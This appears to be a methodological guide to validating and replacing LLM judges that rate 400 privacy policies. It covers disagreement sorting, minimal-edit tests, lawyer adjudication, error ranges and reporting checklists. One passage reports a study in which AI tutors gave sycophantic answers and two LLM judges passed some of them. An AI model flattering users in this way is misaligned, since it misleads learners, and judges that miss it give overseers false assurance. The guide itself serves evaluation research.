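When the group reports which kind of fault is most common, the answer can easily depend on the method, as Beesetty's study shows. The inspector looked for evidence of several kinds of reasoning failure in each solution. The software then tested the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one that matched. "Compositional collapse", in which a model identifies part of a problem and then drops or misuses it, was the most common failure in all twelve models.

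But half of the failures had evidence for more than one category. When Beesetty swapped the order of two tests and changed nothing else, the most common category changed for eleven of the twelve models. Across all six orders, the share of failures classed as collapse ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 percent.

The individual labels were unreliable too. The inspector and the first round of native speakers agreed at close to chance on whether a failure was a collapse (kappa 0.093). The two rounds of native speakers agreed much more (kappa 0.659), so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When Beesetty gave the same inspector model the instructions written for the human reviewers, its kappa with the second round rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the fault was therefore in the original prompt. Both rounds of reviewers had seen the same worked example, though, which may have made them agree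 more.

The labels "defect" and "timing artefact" can overlap in the same way. If the put-back test traces a divergence to a deleted sentence that concerned only the regulator, the original verdict of "meets" was also wrong. The group would then label the divergence a timing artefact if it looked for changed data first, or a defect if it looked for errors first. The group should run both tests on every divergence, record all the results, and report how many cases have evidence for both labels.

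### Testing a judge with minimal edits

The group can also look for errors by making small edits for which people have decided the correct effect in advance. If an edit doesn't affect the criterion, a sound judge should keep its verdict, and if it changes whether the policy meets the criterion, the verdict should change. For a policy whose only relevant sentence is "We will inform affected customers within 72 hours", the edits could be:

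| Edit | Correct effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| put the sentence in a bulleted list | none |
| replace "inform" with "notify" | none |
| replace "72 hours" with "30 days" | "meets" becomes "does not meet" |
| replace "affected customers" with "the regulator" | "meets" becomes "does not meet" |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call the two properties invariance and sensitivity:

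invariance = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. One that always returns "meets" has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity but no invariance.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Models generated the edits, but three people decided whether each edit made the claim stronger, without knowing which sentence had been edited. After this check, 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits remained. The cut-offs were chosen so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90 percent of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of the irrelevant edits (invariance) but changed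 them after only 31.9 percent of the relevant ones (sensitivity). The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1 percent of the relevant edits.

The judges reacted more often to edits that made a claim cover more situations (38.3 percent) than to edits that made it sound more certain (26.2 percent). They reacted least often to edits that removed a hedge such as "may" (21.0 percent). This matters for the 400 policies because the difference between "we may inform customers" and "we will inform customers" can determine whether a policy makes a commitment.

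The true sensitivity could be somewhat higher, because people may have misread some edits and a judge may detect a change too small to show on its scale. The results cover only one kind of criterion, so the group would need to run its own edits to learn how its judges handle privacy policies.

A failed edit test proves that the judge made an error, even if nobody knows the right verdict on the original policy. If model B returns "meets" both before and after an edit that should reverse the verdict, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. The wrong one may be the verdict on the edited text, so the test shows a weakness in the judge but doesn't prove the original judgment wrong. The test also depends on people correctly deciding how the edit should affect the verdict, so they should decide this before seeing any verdicts.

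### When adjudicators legitimately disagree

If two lawyers reach different verdicts, the group should first check whether they used the same passages. If one missed an annex, showing it to both will probably settle the question. If both have read everything and still disagree, as they might about "we aim to inform customers", the case stays unmeasured. A third lawyer could break the tie, but that vote would not prove that either model had made an error.

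Chen and colleagues had this problem with edits that added a clarifying detail to a sentence. Their three annotators agreed on only 40 percent of these edits, but on at least 97 percent of changes to format, tone or word order. One competent reader consistently held that a more precise description changes the claim. The researchers excluded the clarifying edits instead of letting the majority decide.

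The choice of adjudicators can also affect the answer. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared several ways to build reference labels for factual errors in medical texts. An LLM judge could have seemed to raise too many false alarms to be usable if it were compared only with the first annotators' labels. Adjudication changed some labels, and medical experts and fact checkers produced different reference sets. A lawyer and a consumer advocate might likewise read the same policy differently, so the group should decide whose reading the criterion is meant to capture before sending out the cases.

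Adjudicators also need a way to say that a case is undecidable. In Beesetty's second round, reviewers answered "unclear" for 21 of 142 solutions. In the first round, nobody used the equivalent option in 179 judgments. If no adjudicator chooses "unclear", the group should ask whether they knew it was allowed.

### Checking cases where the models agree

On the March copies, models A and B agreed on 364 of the 400 policies. If the lawyers read only the other 36, the group will miss any policies that both models got wrong. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, reviewed all 530 answers on which two LLM judges disagreed and 100 random answers on which they agreed. In ten of those 100, both judges had passed an answer that the researchers classed as sycophantic.

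The group could give the lawyers a random 60 of the 364 policies the models agreed on, mixed in with the disputed ones. If the lawyers find no errors in those 60, the error rate among the agreed verdicts could still be as high as 4.9 percent, by the same formula as for unanimous runs. That would be about 18 policies, half as many as the models disagreed on.

A model's report of no problems can't replace this check. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted serious errors into 713 copies of research papers and asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. The best model, GPT-5, included the inserted error among its first ten suggestions only 39.1 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, and the group can measure this for its own task by planting known errors in a few dozen of the models' verdicts and counting how many the checking model finds.

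## A worked case of sorting and reporting the differences

The group can now sort the 68 policies on which model A's March verdict and model B's September verdict differ. Each policy goes through the same steps in the same order: stability, pattern in the crossed re-run, put-back test, blind reading of the document, and label. The group wrote down these rules before the first run:

- A cell is stable if at least nine of its ten runs agree. A policy is stable if all four of its cells are.
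- A policy passes the put-back test if model B gives the expected verdict in at least nine of ten runs in both directions, with the old passage in the September text and with the new wording in the March text.
- A judgment is wrong if two data-protection lawyers, reading the same text independently and without seeing any verdicts, both reach the opposite verdict.
- Every other divergence is unmeasured, and the reason goes next to the label.

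### From 68 divergences to three labels

Fourteen policies fail the stability check, which is strict. A judge that decided by coin toss would pass in a single cell about 2 percent of the time. A judge that returns its usual verdict nine times out of ten would pass in a single cell 74 percent of the time, but in all four cells just 29 percent of the time. Some of the 14 are therefore only mildly unstable. The group accepts this because wrongly failing a policy leaves it "unmeasured" rather than producing a false finding.

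Among the 54 stable policies, 20 have results that change with the date and 28 have results that change with the model. The other six pass only when model B is used with the September text.

The put-back test succeeds for 17 of the 20 date cases. Even the weakest passing result, a rise from one "meets" in ten runs to nine, would occur by chance about once in 900 tries, so the risk of any false pass among 20 policies is about 2 percent. In the other three cases, restoring the old passage brought back the old verdict in at most seven of ten runs.

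The lawyers then read the 28 model cases and the 17 date cases that passed. They find that model B was wrong in nine of the model cases and model A in five. The other 14 remain unresolved, nine of them because the lawyers disagree about when the 72 hours have to start. In the 17 date cases, both models gave the right verdict on the text they received, so none of these policies has evidence for two labels. The budget for lawyers runs out there, so nobody reads the three failures, the six mixed cases or the 14 unstable ones.

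| | Follows the date | Follows the model | Needs both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergences | 24 | 36 | 8 | 68 |
| Unstable | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Stable | 20 | 28 | 6 | 54 |
| **Label: timing artefact** | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| **Label: defect** | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| **Label: unmeasured** | 7 | 22 | 8 | 37 |

More than half of the divergences remain unmeasured, although the group made over 16,000 calls and paid two lawyers. The totals don't include results from the invented-name test for leakage, which the group has not yet run on the two policies that only model B passed. If that test traced one of these verdicts to a later press release, the totals would become 18, 14 and 36, with the last down from 37.

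### The ledger

The group keeps a ledger with one entry per divergence. Each entry holds the evidence for the label and the finding that would change it. Here is one entry for each label:

| | Insurer | Retailer | Energy supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdict | meets | meets | meets |
| New verdict | does not meet | does not meet | does not meet |
| "Meets" in ten runs: A March, A September, B March, B September | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0, 0 |
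| Put-back test | "meets" in 9 of 10 runs with the old sentence restored, 1 of 10 with it removed | not run, since the relevant text did not change | not run, since the relevant text did not change |
| Blind reading | the deleted sentence promised notice to customers | both lawyers found the 72-hour promise in an annex | one lawyer says "meets", the other "does not meet" |
| **Label** | timing artefact | defect in the new judgment | unmeasured: no agreed answer |
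| What would change the label | the same promise turns up elsewhere in the September text | the annex turns out to cover business customers only | the group decides whether the 72 hours may start when the company confirms a breach |

The retailer's entry also needs a link to the saved input, which shows whether model B missed the annex or never received it. If it never received the annex, changing the judge would not help.

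People leave out the last row more often than any other. It lets a later reader reopen a case without repeating the whole analysis, and to fill it in, the group has to admit when no finding could change its mind. When a label changes, the group adds a dated line and keeps the old one, so anyone can see the totals as originally published.

### How many of the new judgments are wrong

The lawyers have shown nine of model B's verdicts to be wrong. Each of the 37 unmeasured verdicts could be wrong too, so

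9 ≤ wrong new judgments among the 68 ≤ 9 + 37 = 46

This is between 2.25 and 11.5 percent of the 400 policies. By the same reasoning, between 5 and 42 of model A's verdicts on these 68 policies are wrong. The two ranges overlap almost completely.

The range has no probability attached, so it is not a confidence interval, and its midpoint is not a best estimate. Applying the lawyers' nine-to-five split to the other 37 cases would also be a mistake, because the 14 cases they settled were stable and had a clear answer, and the rest are harder. Even for those 14, the split is poor evidence that model A is the better judge, since 14 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly 42 percent of the time.

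The upper limit depends on the lawyers having read the 17 timing cases, because the put-back test doesn't measure correctness. If they hadn't read them, the limit would be 63.

Medical regulators use a similar method for unclear test results. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns manufacturers of tests with two possible outcomes against discarding equivocal results. One option is to calculate the test's performance twice, counting the equivocal results as positive the first time and as negative the second.

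So far the range covers only the divergences. The group had also mixed 60 of the 332 agreeing policies into the lawyers' pile, and the lawyers found no errors in them. Under the formula for unanimous runs, the error rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent, or about 16 of the 332 policies. Adding these to the 46 gives an upper limit of about 62 wrong new judgments, or 15.5 percent of the 400.

The group can also calculate how much the unmeasured cases could change the figure it wants to publish, the share of policies that met the criterion in September. Model B passed 196. All nine of its proven errors were policies it failed but should have passed, so correcting them raises the count to 205. Of the 37 unmeasured policies, model B passed 17 and failed 20. If all 17 passes are wrong, the count falls to 188, and if all 20 failures are wrong, it rises to 225. The share is therefore between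 47 and 56 percent, leaving aside any errors among the policies on which the judgments agreed.

Ranges for subgroups can be much wider than the overall range. Suppose 20 of the 37 unmeasured policies belong to the 50 insurers in the sample. The range for insurers is then 40 percentage points wide, compared with about 5 for the other 350 organisations. This matters for research that uses LLM labels as data. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even a model that is 95 percent accurate can badly distort a comparison between groups when its errors are more common in one of them.

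### What "83 percent agreement" leaves out

The two judgments agreed on 332 of 400 policies, or 83 percent. If the report gives only this figure, readers may mistake it for accuracy, and they can't tell which way the other 68 judgments changed. If all 68 had changed from "meets" to "does not meet", agreement would still be 83 percent, but the number of passing policies would have fallen from 200 to 132.

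The FDA discourages using overall agreement on its own for this reason. It recommends publishing the full table of results:

| | New: "meets" | New: "does not meet" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "meets" | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| Original: "does not meet" | 32 | 168 | 200 |
| Total | 196 | 204 | 400 |

Readers can calculate from this that the new judgment repeated 164 of the 200 original passes (82.0 percent) and 168 of the 200 original failures (84.0 percent). The direction of the comparison has to be clear, because the same 164 passes are 83.7 percent of the 196 passes in the new judgment.

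Counting every divergence as an error by the new model is worse, because it judges correctness without evidence. It would give model B an error rate of 17 percent, but at least 22 of its 68 differing verdicts are right: the 17 where the text had changed and the five where model A had made the mistake. As the FDA notes, a new test may often disagree with the old one because it is better or because it is worse, and no statistical method can distinguish the two cases.

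A subtler mistake is to correct the table after the lawyers have finished. If the group replaced the 14 wrong verdicts with the right ones, agreement would rise to 346 of 400, or 86.5 percent. The FDA calls this practice "discrepant resolution" and advises against it, because it assumes without checking that every agreeing pair is correct, and the corrected table no longer shows what either judge did. The FDA adds that repeating either test on the disputed cases does not show which one is right. If checking every case is impractical, it suggests applying the best available standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting the calculations for this selection.

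The guidance is nonbinding, almost twenty years old and meant for medical devices. But its statistical arguments don't depend on biology, so they apply to any comparison of an old and a new instrument that both return yes or no.

A short summary that avoids these mistakes could read:

Models A and B gave the same verdict on 332 of 400 policies (83.0%). Changes in the policy text explain 17 of the 68 differences. Two lawyers found that one model was wrong in another 14 (model B in nine, model A in five). The remaining 37 are unmeasured, so between 9 and 46 of model B's 68 differing verdicts are wrong. The lawyers found no errors in a random sample of 60 of the 332 policies on which the models agreed, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 4.9%.

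### Fixing the rules before the run

The totals depend on the thresholds. If the group had required only eight of ten runs to agree, some of the 14 unstable policies would have moved on to the later tests, and some of those would now have other labels. Neither threshold is wrong, but if the group saw the verdicts before choosing, it could pick the one that makes model B look better or the number of unmeasured cases look smaller, perhaps without noticing.

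The same goes for the prompt. Camuffo and colleagues compare trying prompts until one gives the desired result to "p-hacking", which means running analyses until one is statistically significant. Cheap model calls make this easy. In their demonstrations, minor choices such as which model to use or how to phrase the prompt shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

Publishing a hash of a prompt in advance is one way to prove that nobody changed it afterwards. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 code changes written by AI agents, did this for every prompt before registering its plan and later published the prompts in full.

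The advance plan for the 400 policies should include the stability threshold, the number of runs, the pass rule for the put-back test, the instructions to the lawyers, the number of agreeing cases they will read, and the point at which the group will stop testing. If a rule turns out to be bad, the group can change it, as long as it reports the totals under both the old and the new rule.

### Which unmeasured cases to test next

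The 37 unmeasured policies need different kinds of work:

| Policies | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | unstable verdict | have the lawyers read the text |
| 9 | dispute over when the 72 hours start | clarify the criterion, then read again |
| 5 | other disagreement or "unclear" | find the passages in dispute, then read again |
| 3 | put-back test failed | undo the edits in batches and check the format |
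| 6 | needs both model and text | put-back test on both models, then reading |

For the unstable policies, having a lawyer read the text is usually a better next step than more runs. More runs would give a more exact estimate of how often model B's verdict changes, but a lawyer can establish what the policy promises. If the text clearly contains the promise, any stored verdict of "does not meet" is a defect, even if the next run would have returned "meets".

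The nine policies in dispute over the starting point are the easiest to settle, because a single decision about the criterion may resolve all of them. That decision would also change the criterion for the other 391 policies, so the group should search those for similar wording and have both models judge the affected ones again.

For the rest, the group can compare the value of a test with its cost:

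priority = (chance that the test changes a decision × harm avoided) / cost of the test

Suppose a blind reading costs 300 euros and has a 30 percent chance of changing what the group does. If a wrong public verdict on a large bank would cause 20,000 euros of harm, the priority is 0.3 × 20,000 / 300, or 20. For a local sports club, where the harm might be 500 euros, the priority is 0.5, so the reading costs more than it is worth. The inputs are guesses, but the gap between 20 and 0.5 is wide enough that they don't need to be exact.

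The high-stakes policies may be longer or more carefully drafted than the others, so the group can't use their error rate to estimate the rate among the rest. If it also wants an estimate for all 37, it has to draw some of the cases at random rather than choose them all by stakes.

### When a decision cannot wait

If the group has to act while cases are still unmeasured, it should first check whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. Suppose a ministry will propose a new law if fewer than 40 percent of organisations make the 72-hour promise. A range of 47 to 56 percent is enough to decide against proposing it, and further tests would waste money. Errors among the agreeing policies wouldn't change this, since another 16 would lower the bottom of the range only to 43 percent. If the ministry's threshold is 50 percent, the group has to report that the data don't settle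 the question.

Decisions about a single organisation leave less room for error because there is no average to rely on. For the energy supplier, the group can choose the action that would do less damage if it is wrong, such as asking the company when its 72 hours begin before publishing that the policy falls short. It can also publish both verdicts and explain why they differ, or leave the company out of the ranking until the criterion is clear.

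Camuffo and colleagues go further and advise against LLM annotation for high-stakes assessments of individuals, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, except as advice under strict human oversight. They also advise against it where experts genuinely disagree about the right answer. By that standard, nobody should fine the energy supplier because of either model's verdict, even if the verdict were stable.

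### When to keep the old judge

If the group mainly wants to follow a trend, it should keep model A for as long as it can. In the crossed re-run, the share of passing policies rose under either model, but switching models halfway showed a fall of 1 point instead.

The case for keeping A is weaker when individual verdicts matter most. The lawyers found errors by both models, and the evidence doesn't favour either. The group could then use both models and send every disagreement to a person. This costs more and still misses errors the models share, but it catches errors that only one of them makes.

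The group may switch for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for example because the provider is about to retire A or because A can't read the longest policies. It should then run both judges side by side for at least one full round, because it can't reconstruct the overlap later. With an open-weight model, the group decides when to switch. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment accepted by *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) call for psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their use of LLMs.

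### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two of that comment's four writers, McLoughlin and Crockett, also worked on such a standard. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, a list of 14 items. A panel of up to 80 experts chose the items in two rounds of voting, and each item needed more than two-thirds of the votes, a threshold the team had preregistered. The core items include the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the full prompts, human validation, any processing of the output, and the code.

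These items cover most of what another team needs to attempt a re-run, but none of them requires one. Comparison with other models and the risk of leaked training data did not reach the threshold, so GUIDE-LLM lists them as optional. A study of the 400 policies could therefore complete all 14 core items with model A's March run alone. This is reasonable for a minimum standard, since many studies use a model only once, but it is not enough for a group that publishes a new ranking every six months.

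Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, come closer with 45 questions for LLM judges. These cover whether the results appear separately as well as in aggregate, what harm incorrect results could cause, and, for judges in continuous use, how the team plans to maintain or retire the system. They also object to the common shortcut of treating a judge as valid for a new task because an earlier study validated it for another. The questions prompt a team to think about replacing its judge, but they don't give a procedure for sorting the differences afterwards.

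Other guidelines are more specialised. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes an eight-item checklist for software-engineering research that includes model versions, prompts and logs, human validation and limitations. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks teams to state whether the model evaluates the output of other models or annotates text that no model wrote, as the policy judge does. Yang and colleagues want reports to give the number of valid cases, the number the parser could read and the treatment of ties. Nobody can check a figure such as 68 out of 400 without these details.

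Official rules offer even less help. US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, but the new version excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It therefore has no rule for a bank that replaces one LLM judge with another.

A group that repeats its judgments can fill in GUIDE-LLM for each model and add a page of its own with the following:

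- both as-of dates, both snapshot dates and both training cutoffs
- the full table of original and new verdicts, as counts and percentages
- each model's noise floor
- the number of divergences under each label, with the reasons for "unmeasured"
- the range for wrong judgments, and the size and result of the check on agreeing cases
- the rules it fixed in advance, and any it changed later
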